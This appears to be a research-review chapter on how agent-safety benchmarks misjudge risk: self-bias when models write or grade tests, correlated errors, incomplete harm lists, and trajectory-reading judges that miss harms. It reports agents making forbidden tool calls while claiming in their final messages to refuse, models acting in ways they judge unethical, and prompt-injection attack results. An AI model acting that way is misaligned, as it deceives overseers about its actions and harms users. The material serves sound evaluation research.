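Mathematics has answers that people can check. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied a less clear-cut task, translation, in which one model can write the texts and also grade the results. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts per language direction, all three translated them, and the author scored each translation from 1 to 6. The researchers converted the scores into rankings and defined bias as

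bias(M) = rank that M gives itself − average rank that the other models give M

First place is 1, so a negative number means that a model ranks itself higher than its peers do. Yuan and colleagues' definition uses the opposite sign. This bias is also measured in a different unit, places in a ranking, so the sizes of −0.55 and 0.103 can't be compared.

The table gives average ranks for translations into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. Each column is one model's test.

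| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

Every model ranked first on its own test. Claude's average rank was 1.12 on its own test, and 1.56 and 1.78 on the other two models' tests, for an average of 1.67 on those two. Its bias is the difference, 1.12 − 1.67 = −0.55.

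Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1 can't all be the best translator, so a bias is hard to dispute, though its size is less certain. Gemini and GPT-4.1 both favour themselves, which lowers Claude in their rankings and makes Claude's rating of itself look more inflated than it is. With only two peers per model, this could considerably affect the estimated size of the bias.

Xu and colleagues also measured the effects of writing and judging separately. They isolated the effect of writing by scoring the translations with MetricX-QE, a translation-scoring model from outside the three families, and the effect of judging by using texts that people had written.

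| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judges the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

They conclude that the biases from writing a test and judging it compound. That fits Claude, whose bias grew from −0.093 to −0.550 when it judged the test as well as writing it. It fits Gemini and GPT-4.1 less well, since both showed more bias when judging people's texts than when doing both jobs. The texts were different, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but judging looks like the bigger problem for all three models. A test builder who can replace the model in only one role should probably replace it as the judge.

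An experiment with more varied texts supports this. From each set of 200, Xu and colleagues picked the 50 texts least like the model's other texts and the 50 most like them. With the outside scorer, Claude's writing bias was closer to zero on the varied texts (0.045) than on the repetitive ones (−0.205). When Claude judged, variety made little difference, with a bias of −0.600 on the varied texts and −0.685 on the repetitive ones.

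### Why the languages matter

The researchers chose languages with little online text because the models translate common languages too well for a test to separate them. On GPT-4.1's Chinese-to-English test, the three translators' average scores ranged from 5.980 to 5.987 out of 6. A model might still rank itself first, but only by a trivial margin.

The choice of languages also makes the bias larger than a builder should expect in English, because the models write oddly in languages they know less well. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba repeat a phrase over and over. One Aymara text about mobile phones repeats the word *lurawinak* dozens of times, and Gemini translated the repetition as "various other activities". Gemini was slightly better than the other models at cleaning up such texts, which helped it on its own test. But this can't explain Claude's result, because none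 of Claude's texts had the problem.

When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, the biases ranged from −0.15 to 0.14, with no consistent direction. On open-ended chatbot questions, the bias in English and Korean was close to zero for Gemini and Claude but about −0.2 for GPT-4.1, nearly the same as its bias in Bemba. An agent test in English therefore seems more likely to have a small bias than a large one, though GPT-4.1's results show that some bias can remain.

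In the same study, models wrote easier texts when they also had to supply a reference translation. For Bemba, the error score of translations of Gemini's texts fell from 8.49 to 2.73. A model that has to write both a test case and its safe answer, as in SIRAJ, may likewise avoid situations where the safe answer is unclear to it, which are often the ones worth testing. Asking for the situation first and having someone else work out the answer would at least remove the incentive to avoid them.

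### Tests chosen because models fail them

Agent-safety tests often have no answer key like those for math problems. A judge model may decide each verdict from general criteria, and the translation results are then the closer comparison. If a rule checks the payment log instead, the tested model can't pass by being persuasive, but a model may have written the rule, as with VERA's checking scripts. If the script misses a kind of unsafe payment, a model that makes that payment will pass.

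Safety researchers also often look for situations that bring out bad behaviour, whereas a mathematics test should have questions that some models get right and others get wrong. They may choose a generator for its ability to produce such situations. *CuBEs* (2026), which tests how models behave in different cultural settings, compared seven models as simulated users. Each held three-turn conversations with a fixed panel of tested models and was scored on how strongly the unwanted behaviour appeared. The builders chose Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which came close to the top score at the lowest cost. Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge, so the choice of simulator was a little circular too.

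Keeping only the cases a model fails can lower its score on its own test. Suppose models A and B are equally safe, each misbehaves in 20 of 100 draft cases, and their failures are independent. The builder tries the drafts on A and keeps the 20 it failed. If both models repeat their earlier behaviour, A will score 0% on the finished test and B will score about 80%. If A also wrote the drafts, its self-bias will be strongly negative. In practice the gap would be smaller, because agents don't behave the same way on every run and similar models tend to fail in similar cases.

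*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) comes close to testing whether models score better on tests they wrote. It uses a reasoning task in which models look for anomalies in short texts. One model writes the problems, tries to solve them and checks that they are fair, and the competition between its writer and solver roles makes the problems harder. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B each had the highest score of twelve models on the first drafts of their own problems. After the problems were made harder, none of the four models that wrote tests came first on its own, and Llama fell to fourth.

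By Yuan and colleagues' formula, the four generators have an average self-bias of about 0.013 on the first drafts and −0.008 on the final problems. The drop is in the direction we'd expect, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

A strong generator can also make a test hard for every model. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used an auditor model to question other models about safety and legal matters in Norwegian. The tested model affected the score most, but the auditor and the judge also had substantial effects. When GPT-5 was the auditor, even the safe models scored so badly that the differences between them collapsed. The authors recommend matching the auditor's ability to that of the tested models.

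If GPT-5 scored 60% on a test it wrote and 80% on a weaker model's test, its own test might be especially hard for GPT-5, or it might be harder for all models. Comparing GPT-5 with other models on both tests would separate self-bias from general difficulty. Gautam and colleagues' main experiments don't allow this comparison across model families, because all the tested models were versions of Qwen3.5.

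### What direct tests have found

The most direct measurement on a safety benchmark is from a test of chatbots. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JMedEthicBench*, tested 22 models on Japanese conversations that press a model to break the rules of medical ethics. Several models wrote the conversations, and two models scored the replies from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). For three of the model families that had written conversations, the researchers compared scores on 300 conversations from the tested model's own family with scores on 300 from other families, adjusting for each model's overall safety and each conversation's difficulty.

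None of the three model families had an advantage on conversations it wrote. Gemini and Qwen models showed almost no difference (−0.05 and −0.09 points), while Claude models scored 1.11 points lower than expected, possibly because Claude is good at finding its own weaknesses.

A ceiling effect could also explain the result. The Claude models averaged 8.81 out of 10, so they had little room to improve on easy conversations. Suppose other models score 5 on hard conversations and 8 on easy ones, while Claude scores 9 and 9.5. Claude's lead shrinks from 4 points to 1.5 on the easy conversations, even though its own score rises. If Claude had written the easy conversations, the adjustment would make that smaller lead look like a disadvantage. The unadjusted scores for each pair of author and tested model would help show whether this happened.

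Liu and colleagues kept a harmful question only if at least two of five models refused to answer it, which is the opposite of selecting for failure. This filter could favour those models' families in later testing, but the researchers found no consistent sign of this. Claude and GPT models scored well above three general-purpose models from families outside the filter, but Gemini and DeepSeek models scored below them. With only three models in the comparison group, the comparison could easily have missed a modest advantage.

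*DevBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, found a similar result. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 684 candidate problems. After controlling for the model, the programming language and the type of problem, the effect of being in the same family as the model that wrote the problems was small and not statistically significant. The models also ranked in nearly the same order on all three sets. However, the analysis measured the effect of sharing a family, and the effect may be stronger when a model is tested on problems it wrote itself.

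Judges don't always favor models from their own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, tested several frontier models and also used them as judges. Its builders regraded the answers with each judge alone and found no strong tendency for judges to go easier on their own family. The comparisons between models stayed stable except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge, and Gemini also agreed least with people. This is less bias than the translation experiments would suggest, possibly because whether a reply puts a child at risk is less a matter of taste than whether a translation reads well.

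None of these benchmarks tests agents, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of self-bias on an agent-safety benchmark. Self-bias could have affected Bloom's published results, in which Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, played the users and tools, judged the transcripts, and was one of the tested models. Gupta and colleagues compared its judgements with human labels on 40 transcripts and found a correlation of 0.86. This is a useful check on the judge, but it doesn't show whether Opus 4.1 was easier or harder on itself.

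Researchers found that scores depend on which model runs the conversation. In one experiment, they instructed Claude models to show odd traits, such as becoming steadily more cheerful, and had four models try to bring the traits out. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the cheerful model scored only about one point above a normal one on a ten-point scale. With the other three, the gap was about six points. Opus 4.1 was the best of the four at exposing the traits. It may be good at this in general, or it may be especially good with other Claude models. Opus 4.1 also wrote the scenarios and judged the results, so we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

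A proper test for the email-and-payment assistant would need perhaps four models from different companies. Each would write two hundred cases under the same headings, and the assistant would then run all eight hundred cases with each model in turn. People would check the expected answers, and fixed rules would decide as many verdicts as possible. The builders would record the results before and after discarding any cases, which would show how much of any bias came from choosing which cases to keep.

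Anyone using the formula would also have to choose which rate to put in it. Suppose a model is safe in 99% of the cases it wrote, and the group averages 98% on those same cases. Its relative score is 1.01, which makes the difference look negligible. If the score is calculated from unsafe runs instead, 1% is divided by 2% to give 0.5, and the model appears to cause half as much harm as the others. Both figures are correct, but a business owner choosing an assistant would care more about the second.

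## When gaps shared by the test writer and the tested agent distort a safety score

The owner of the email-and-payment assistant wants to know how often it will cause harm in daily use. A benchmark gives only the rate on its own test cases, which leave some harms out. The score can still be about right despite these gaps. For example, if the assistant handles runaway payments about as well as it handles phishing, a test made up entirely of phishing will give roughly the right failure rate.

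### When a missing harm changes the score

Let w be the share of risky situations in real use that involve harms missing from the benchmark's list. The agent fails at a rate f_L on listed harms and f_U on unlisted ones. The benchmark measures only f_L, so:

true failure rate = (1 − w) f_L + w f_U

true rate − measured rate = w (f_U − f_L)

The benchmark's failure rate matches the agent's true failure rate if the list of harms is complete, or if the agent fails equally often on listed and unlisted harms. If the agent fails less often on the unlisted harms, the benchmark makes it look more dangerous than it is.

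In this invented example, 30% of risky situations are outside the list (w = 0.3).

| | Fails on listed harms | Fails on unlisted harms | Benchmark score | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5% | 30% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Agent B | 10% | 12% | 10% | 10.6% |

The benchmark makes A look twice as safe as B, but B causes slightly less harm in use. The order reverses once w passes about 22%.

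The benchmark ranks the two agents incorrectly because A's failure rate is 25 percentage points higher on unlisted harms than on listed ones, while B's is only two points higher. If both agents had failed ten points more often on unlisted harms, the benchmark would have understated each overall failure rate by three points and still ranked the agents correctly.

Suppose agent A runs on the model that wrote a benchmark's list of harms, and agent B runs on a different model. The benchmark will tend to make A look safer than it is if agents fail more often at harms that models similar to their own don't list. Models do leave harms off their lists, but that alone doesn't show that agents fail at those harms more often.

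### Do similar models make the same mistakes?

The best evidence that models share weaknesses comes from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

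Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is needed because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

which is 0 for two models that agree only as often as their accuracy predicts. It rose as models became more capable.

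More recent models still seem to share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

These percentages show which wrong answer the models choose when they are wrong. Exam questions often include one tempting wrong option, which would lead any two confused models to the same answer. For a safety score, it matters more whether two models fail on the same cases.

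Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured that more directly. They had pairs of models judge the same factual claims and counted the false claims that both accepted. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would share 4% if their errors were independent, and 9.8% if ρ were 0.36.

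When the researchers used a simple classifier called a probe to read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the average correlation between two models was lower if they came from different families (0.26) than if they came from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. Choosing a model that makes fewer mistakes can matter more than choosing one from a different company.

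The equation also fits a harm list, if one model's "error" is leaving a harm out and the other's is failing at it. With f for the agent's true failure rate, some rearranging gives

true rate − measured rate = ρ √[w f(1 − f) ÷ (1 − w)]

Agent A's gap of 7.5 points corresponds to a correlation of 0.35, and agent B's gap of 0.6 points corresponds to a correlation of 0.03. If A's correlation were 0.26, with w and the true failure rate unchanged, its gap would still be 5.6 points. So if the figures for factual claims also applied here, having another company's model write the list would reduce the gap only modestly.

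Gorbett and colleagues' results may well not carry over to agent safety tests, because they gave both models the same task. Listing a harm and avoiding it are different tasks, so the correlation between the test writer's gaps and the agent's is probably lower. Nobody seems to have measured it for agents.

Agents' failures may also vary more from model to model than exam answers do. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared two older models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. Llama often broke the rules even in the baseline scenarios, while Mistral followed them there but did much worse in ambiguous or complex ones. Two models are weak evidence about agents in general, but a list written around Mistral's weaknesses would have missed some of Llama's.

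The unlisted share w may be large for coding agents. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collected 547 confirmed failures from GitHub's public issue trackers. The most consequential ones happened during ordinary tasks rather than deliberate misuse, and the paper concludes that existing benchmarks measure something different from the failures that occur in use.

Issue tracker reports show that agents fail in situations that benchmarks neglect, but not that they fail at a higher rate there. The trackers record when an agent deletes the wrong folder, but not how often agents clean up folders correctly. If ordinary tasks are a thousand times more common than attacks, most failures can come from ordinary tasks even if each one is much safer.

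### Agents fail at harms they can name

For shared gaps to distort the score, a model must also be better at avoiding the harms it would list than the ones it would omit. If being able to list a harm made a model no better at avoiding it, an agent would fail equally often on listed and unlisted harms, and the benchmark would measure its failure rate correctly.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested nine models, mostly from 2024, on 328 risky situations. Each model faced the same situation in three forms:

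| Test | What the model had to do | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Say whether an action is risky, from a short description | Over 98% |
| Identification | Say whether the full record of an agent's run is risky | 60.3% to 88.4% |
| Execution | Take over just before the risky action and act safely | 4.8% to 25.6% |

For example, a model might classify deleting files without checking whether they matter as risky, then do it when a user asks it to free up disk space. Tang and colleagues note that *PrivacyLens*, a 2024 benchmark, had already found a similar gap between models' answers about privacy and their actions.

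The study's design exaggerates this contrast. The researchers built all three tests from runs in which an agent had already done something risky, so the execution test contains situations in which agents are known to act riskily. The correct answer to every knowledge question was "yes", so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. The models also recognised almost all of the harms, so we can't tell from the study whether agents do even worse on harms the models don't recognise.

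The knowledge was still useful, however. Adding safety instructions to the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the execution test from 18.3% to 55.2%. Having the same model check each proposed action, using a short abstract description of the situation, raised it to 79.6%. If a developer writes such instructions from a benchmark's list, f_L will probably fall by more than f_U, which would widen the gap between the score and the agent's actual safety.

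More recent models still act in ways that contradict what they write. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in simulated workplaces such as a pharmaceutical company, and counted the runs in which a model refused a request in its final message but had made a forbidden tool call. In one run, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection rules while it looked up clinical records and exported a document. Even with a system prompt that told the models to check whether each action was authorised, this happened in 219 of the roughly 4,500 runs with improper requests (about 5%), and at least once with every model.

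Some of these cases are less hypocritical than they sound. In most of the workplaces, any call to a tool that read sensitive data counted as forbidden, and the researchers scored only the message that came after all the tool calls. So an agent that opened a file, realised what was in it and then refused to pass it on would count as both refusing and breaking the rule. A finding from *ODCV-Bench*, which Cartagena and Teixeira also cite, is harder to excuse. Models judged their own actions unethical in up to 93.5% of cases.

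This is bad for safety but mildly reassuring about the scores, because an agent that commits harms it can name will also fail on the benchmark, where people can see it. It also means that a harm's absence from a model's list is fairly weak evidence that a similar model will commit it.

### When one list shapes the training and the test

Training can lower an agent's failure rate much more than knowledge alone can, but it can also produce an agent like A. Suppose an agent fails 40% of the time on every kind of harm, and its developer trains it on cases written from the benchmark's list. Its failure rate falls to 5% on listed harms and 30% on unlisted ones. The benchmark shows an improvement of 35 points. With w = 0.3, the true failure rate falls from 40% to 12.5%, an improvement of 27.5 points. The training has clearly worked, but the benchmark overstates the improvement by 7.5 points.

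Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAgent*, used one list in this way and tested how far the results extended beyond it. They took ten types of risk from R-Judge, such as leaked private data and financial loss, and had GPT-4o write 500 instructions that could lead an agent into them. An agent carried out these instructions with simulated tools until it was about to do something unsafe. It then revised that action until an evaluator model accepted it as safe. The researchers trained four open models on the revised actions.

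They tested the models on 50 new scenarios, called SEDA, that the same method had generated from the same ten risks. They also used 50 scenarios based on the older ToolEmu benchmark and 32 cases that people had found by working with a real computer terminal. The table gives the average share of cases in which the four models acted safely.

| Test | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
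|---|---|---|---|
| SEDA, from the same ten risks | 18.7% | 67.5% | 48.8 |
| ToolEmu scenarios | 27.0% | 68.5% | 41.5 |
| Real terminal cases | 36.0% | 64.9% | 28.9 |

The models improved most on SEDA, the test that shares its risk list with the training data, which is consistent with the worry. But they finished at almost the same level on all three tests, and the gains differ mainly because the models started lower on SEDA. If the training had taught them only how to pass SEDA, they should have done noticeably worse on the terminal cases.

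Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a more direct check in a preprint that calls the system AutoSafe. They left two of the ten risk types out of training, then tested the models on those two. The models did 28% better than untrained ones and only 2.3% to 3.6% worse than models trained on all ten. On this evidence, training on listed harms lowers f_U nearly as much as f_L.

That is the best evidence against the worry, but it has limits. The two missing risks were on R-Judge's list, and the test scenarios used the same kinds of instructions and simulated tools, so these risks resemble the other eight more than a harm nobody has thought of would. One evaluator model also both approved the actions used in training and scored the tests, and its agreement with people was moderate (0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 between two people). If it wrongly accepts an unsafe action,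 the training can teach the agent that action and the test will reward it.

On a larger scale, Shanghai AI Laboratory used one three-part taxonomy to build its benchmark, *ATBench*, and to guide the training data for a guard model, which is a judge model trained specifically for safety. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes the guard. The table compares two versions of it with GPT-5.4 and includes R-Judge as a test from other researchers.

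| Accuracy | GPT-5.4 | AgentDoG 1.5, 4B | AgentDoG 1.5, 4B unified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench, naming the risk source, failure mode and harm | 25.8% | 55.2% | 20.7% |
| ATBench, safe or unsafe | 73.7% | 72.4% | 78.4% |
| R-Judge, safe or unsafe | 93.3% | 92.2% | 90.4% |

The standard 4B guard beats GPT-5.4 by almost 30 points at naming the taxonomy's labels but is slightly worse at deciding whether a run was safe. Much of its lead probably comes from learning how the laboratory applies its labels, which GPT-5.4 had no chance to practise. People find the labels difficult too, and agreed on the failure mode only 67.3% of the time. The unified version, which does both tasks, is the most accurate of the three at judging whether a run was safe on ATBench, the laboratory's benchmark, but the least accurate on R-Judge. Someone choosing a guard from ATBench alone would therefore pick it over GPT-5.4,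 even though GPT-5.4 is more accurate on R-Judge.

Training on the taxonomy still improved accuracy on a different benchmark, R-Judge. *ATBench* reports that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, rose from 81.0% to 87.6% on R-Judge after training on 2,000 new records from the program that had generated the ATBench benchmark.

The AgentDoG researchers also trained an agent, not just a guard, and tested it on benchmarks from other groups. They compared a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained only on ordinary tool use with one that also saw 28,705 safety examples built from the taxonomy:

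| Benchmark | Ordinary training | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harm score (lower is better) | 45.6% | 20.3% |
| AgentSecurityBench, successful attacks (lower is better) | 85.2% | 23.8% |
| Agent-SafetyBench, safe runs (higher is better) | 49.3% | 53.2% |

The large gains are on benchmarks of harmful requests and attacks, and the safety examples mostly show an agent resisting a danger someone has planted. Agent-SafetyBench also tests for carelessness, such as paying the wrong person named John, and training on the examples added only four points there. This is what we'd expect if training lowered the failure rate for the dangers on the list and did little for others, but the benchmarks differ in other ways, so this isn't proof.

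Part of the improvement may also come from the agent doing less, since an agent that takes fewer actions has fewer chances to take a harmful one. On AgentDyn, another benchmark of attacks, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 6%, although on AgentDojo, a similar benchmark, it rose from 36% to 43%.

### When the judge shares the gap

Even a complete set of test cases gives the wrong score if the judge misses some of the failures. If the judge catches a share c of the failures and raises no false alarms, the benchmark's score is c × f_L, where f_L is the agent's true failure rate on the test cases. An agent that fails 10% of the time would score about 5% with a judge that catches half of the failures.

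A judge model may be especially likely to miss mistakes it would make itself. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark other models' answers to exam questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for the models' real accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the exam, Llama scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B, 51% to 41%.

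A judge can also miss a harm because it doesn't check where the evidence is. Most judges read only the trajectory, the record of what the agent did and said. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, give the example of an agent that emails a presentation to a group, as its user asked. The record looks routine, and a judge can see the harm only by opening the group's membership list, which includes someone outside the company.

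The researchers compared three judges that used the same model and the same description of harm. One had the trajectory, another had tools for inspecting the files, accounts and settings the agent had left behind, and the third had both. The table shows the share of confirmed harms that each judge found in three test environments.

| Environment | Confirmed harms | Trajectory only | Environment only | One judge with both | Either separate judge |
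|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 68% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Web browser | 22 | 23% | 95% | 91% | 95% |
| Desktop computer (OS-Harm) | 61 | 67% | 64% | 69% | 77% |

In the file system and browser together, the trajectory judge found 53% of the harms, and the two separate judges found 94% between them. Most of this gain comes from inspecting the environment, since the judge that inspected only the environment found 91%.

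The gain was much smaller on OS-Harm, where people had identified the harms by reading trajectories. Some of those harms were cases where the agent followed a malicious instruction without changing anything in the environment. Blocked attempts can be common. In one set of scenarios in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases and succeeded in 41% of cases.

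Using both judges also raised more false alarms, wrongly flagging 15 of the 86 harmless runs in OS-Harm, compared with six for the trajectory judge alone. Giving one judge both kinds of evidence was cheaper but made that judge less thorough. On OS-Harm, it made about half as many tool calls as the judge that had only the environment, apparently because it relied on the agent's account of what had happened.

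That account can mislead. The trajectory judge missed 31 harms in the file system and browser, and in 27 of them its explanation mentioned that the action was authorised, routine or what the user had asked for. In a small experiment where the agent did the same thing in every run, the trajectory judge caught the harm in four of six runs, but in only one of six when the prompt described the agent's work as authorised. With so few runs, the drop could be due to chance. The judge that inspected the environment caught the harm in all six runs with either prompt.

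All this concerns where a judge looks, not which harms it looks for. Setia and colleagues kept the description of harm fixed so that only the evidence would vary. They used one general definition for the file system and browser. For OS-Harm, the description named misuse, malicious instructions and accidents, with a final category for anything else. Under either description, a judge could still report a harm that its writers hadn't thought of. The 94% is also a share of harms that someone had planned, because the researchers needed a way to confirm each one.

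We therefore don't know how much a judge misses when its instructions contain a narrower list. One example in *ATBench* is slightly reassuring. The danger was in a tool's description, and all four judge models labeled the run unsafe, although most attributed the danger to something more familiar, such as the user's request. A judge can apparently recognize that a run is unsafe without classifying the danger correctly.

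Anyone with a set of labelled runs could test whether the judge depends on its list of harm categories by deleting one category from its instructions. Suppose the judge catches nine in ten payment errors with "financial loss" on the list. If it still catches nine in ten without that category, the list hardly matters. If it catches only five in ten, whoever wrote the list also decided which failures the benchmark counts.

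## Measuring what a test suite leaves out

The gap between an agent's score and its true failure rate depends on w, the share of risky situations that involve harms missing from the benchmark. Nobody can calculate w for a real benchmark, because that would require a complete list of harms. If the developers had such a list, they would have included the missing harms in the benchmark.

Researchers have tried to get around this in two ways. Li and colleagues compared 40 benchmarks with a broader list of risks to look for risks that the benchmarks didn't test. Chen and colleagues instead tested how agents behave, using SafeAudit, the system that produced the uncovered rate.

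### Forty benchmarks against ten categories

Li and colleagues recorded which of ten risk categories each of the 40 benchmarks was mainly designed to test. Some benchmarks have more than one main category.

| Risk category | Benchmarks mainly about it |
|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 |
| Memory and stored information | 7 |
| Autonomy and human control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Malicious instructions hidden in data | 5 |
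| Tool misuse | 5 |
| Harmful requests from the user | 4 |
| Pursuing a goal in the wrong way | 4 |
| Effects on the agent's surroundings | 3 |
| Robustness | 0 |

Robustness here includes whether an agent stays safe when someone rewords a request, and whether an early mistake spreads through later steps. Seven benchmarks touch on robustness, but none is mainly about it.

Li and colleagues also recorded where the danger comes from. In 13 benchmarks it comes from the agent's surroundings, such as a malicious email, and in four from a harmful user request. Only six test the agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown. Of the rest, nine involve several agents, and eight put the agent under pressure from the task, for example with a target it can meet only by breaking a rule.

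The finding that benchmarks favour external threats rests on a count of 17 to six. Eight other benchmarks test whether an agent will break a rule to meet a target. They involve no attacker, so one could reasonably add them to the six, which would narrow the count to 17 to 14.

Broad categories can also hide large gaps. Seven benchmarks cover memory, and the six devoted to it all test attacks, such as planting false information in the agent's stored notes. None tests whether compaction makes an agent lose a safety instruction, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox. Li and colleagues noticed this gap partly because they knew about her case, which they cite. A list of ten headings hides the gap under memory, but a list of a hundred more specific harms would show that compaction has no tests.

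Li and colleagues drew their ten categories from the research literature, citing four earlier surveys, so a harm that researchers haven't studied is unlikely to have a category. Two members of the group also helped write *ODCV-Bench*, one of the four benchmarks on pursuing goals in the wrong way. People are more likely to include a heading for a subject they work on, though there's nothing improper about the overlap.

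One researcher filled in the table, which also covers five related datasets and defences. Three language models then reviewed its 450 cells and suggested no changes to 99.1% of them. Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates how reliable the coding is, because the models could see the existing answers. Checking the cells also couldn't show whether the table needed an eleventh category.

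### Do the benchmarks agree about which models are safe?

The gaps would matter less to someone choosing a model if every benchmark ranked the models in the same order. Li and colleagues found no such agreement when they compared twelve models' results on AgentHarm (harmful requests), AgentDojo and InjecAgent (hidden instructions), and ODCV-Bench. They measured agreement with Kendall's W. When there are no ties, the formula is

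W = 12S ÷ [m²(n³ − n)]

where m is the number of benchmarks and n the number of models. To get S, add up each model's ranks, subtract the average total from each model's total, and sum the squares of the differences. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical.

The reported figure of 0.10 covers the eleven models with complete results and is lower than the 0.25 that four random rankings would give on average.

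The InjecAgent results are of little use for ranking these eleven models, because ten of them failed none of its 50 cases and the other failed one.

The AgentDojo scores may also be inverted. They show GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro falling for every attack, while Grok 4.20, the least safe of the eleven models on the other three benchmarks, fell for only 40%. Li and colleagues calculated these rates as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score. But *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence against hidden instructions, says the security check requires the attacker's goal to be completed. If so, the reported rates are the share of attacks that failed.

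The security score is easy to read backwards. The documentation for Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version of the benchmark for the Inspect testing software that Li and colleagues used, describes security as avoiding the attacker's goal but then, in brackets, as the attack success rate, which is the opposite. It also reports that the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell for 8.5% of attacks, so a 100% attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 would be a strange deterioration. In one set of hidden-instruction attacks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), Opus 4.6 fell for 9.5% and GPT-5.4 for 58.1%.

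Li and colleagues argue that the 100% scores reflect real vulnerability, because models ranked similarly across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. But the rankings would match from one workplace to the next just as well if all the scores were reversed.

The result depends heavily on the direction of the AgentDojo scores. Recalculating W from the published scores, with the standard correction for ties, gives about 0.19. Reversing the AgentDojo scores raises it to about 0.56, which random rankings would rarely produce. Much of that agreement comes from Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe model on all four benchmarks. Without it, the remaining agreement could easily be chance. The survey is useful evidence about which subjects benchmarks cover, but I would put little weight on its finding that they rank models differently.

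The evidence is firmer that the choice of cases can change a comparison between models. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's original attacks, which have fixed goals, succeeded at most 2.2% of the time on a single attempt against each of seven models. The rates were 0.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.7% for Claude Opus 5. The researchers then tried attacks that steer the agent towards a wrong result close to its actual task. These succeeded 13.7% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, about four times the 3.4% rate against Claude Opus 5.

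NIST, the US standards agency, reports a similar result for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply when evaluators wrote new attacks specifically for it. A near-zero failure rate may mean only that a benchmark lacks the cases the model would fail.

### How SafeAudit finds uncovered cases

SafeAudit measures what a benchmark leaves out without using a reference list of harms. Chen and colleagues treat a failure as covered if a safety rule learned from the benchmark would prevent it. Their procedure has four steps.

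1. **List chains of tool calls.** A model, GPT-5-mini, reads descriptions of the agent's tools and proposes 25 ways for a task to go wrong. Each is a chain of about three to five calls in which one call returns something ambiguous, deceptive or out of date and a later call relies on it.
2. **Write the cases.** The model turns each chain into 20 test cases, for a total of 500. It varies the user's job, the business and how much the user leaves to the agent's judgement.
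3. **Extract the rules.** A model reads each case in the existing benchmark and writes a rule that begins with "MUST" or "MUST NOT". A program picks the rule that makes the most benchmark cases safe, sets those cases aside and repeats the process. A person then removes rules that duplicate each other. Agent-SafetyBench's email environment ends up with 12 rules.
4. **Test the agent.** The agent attempts the new cases with the first rule in its instructions. Cases it handles safely drop out, and it tries the rest with the next rule. Cases that are still unsafe after the last rule count as uncovered.

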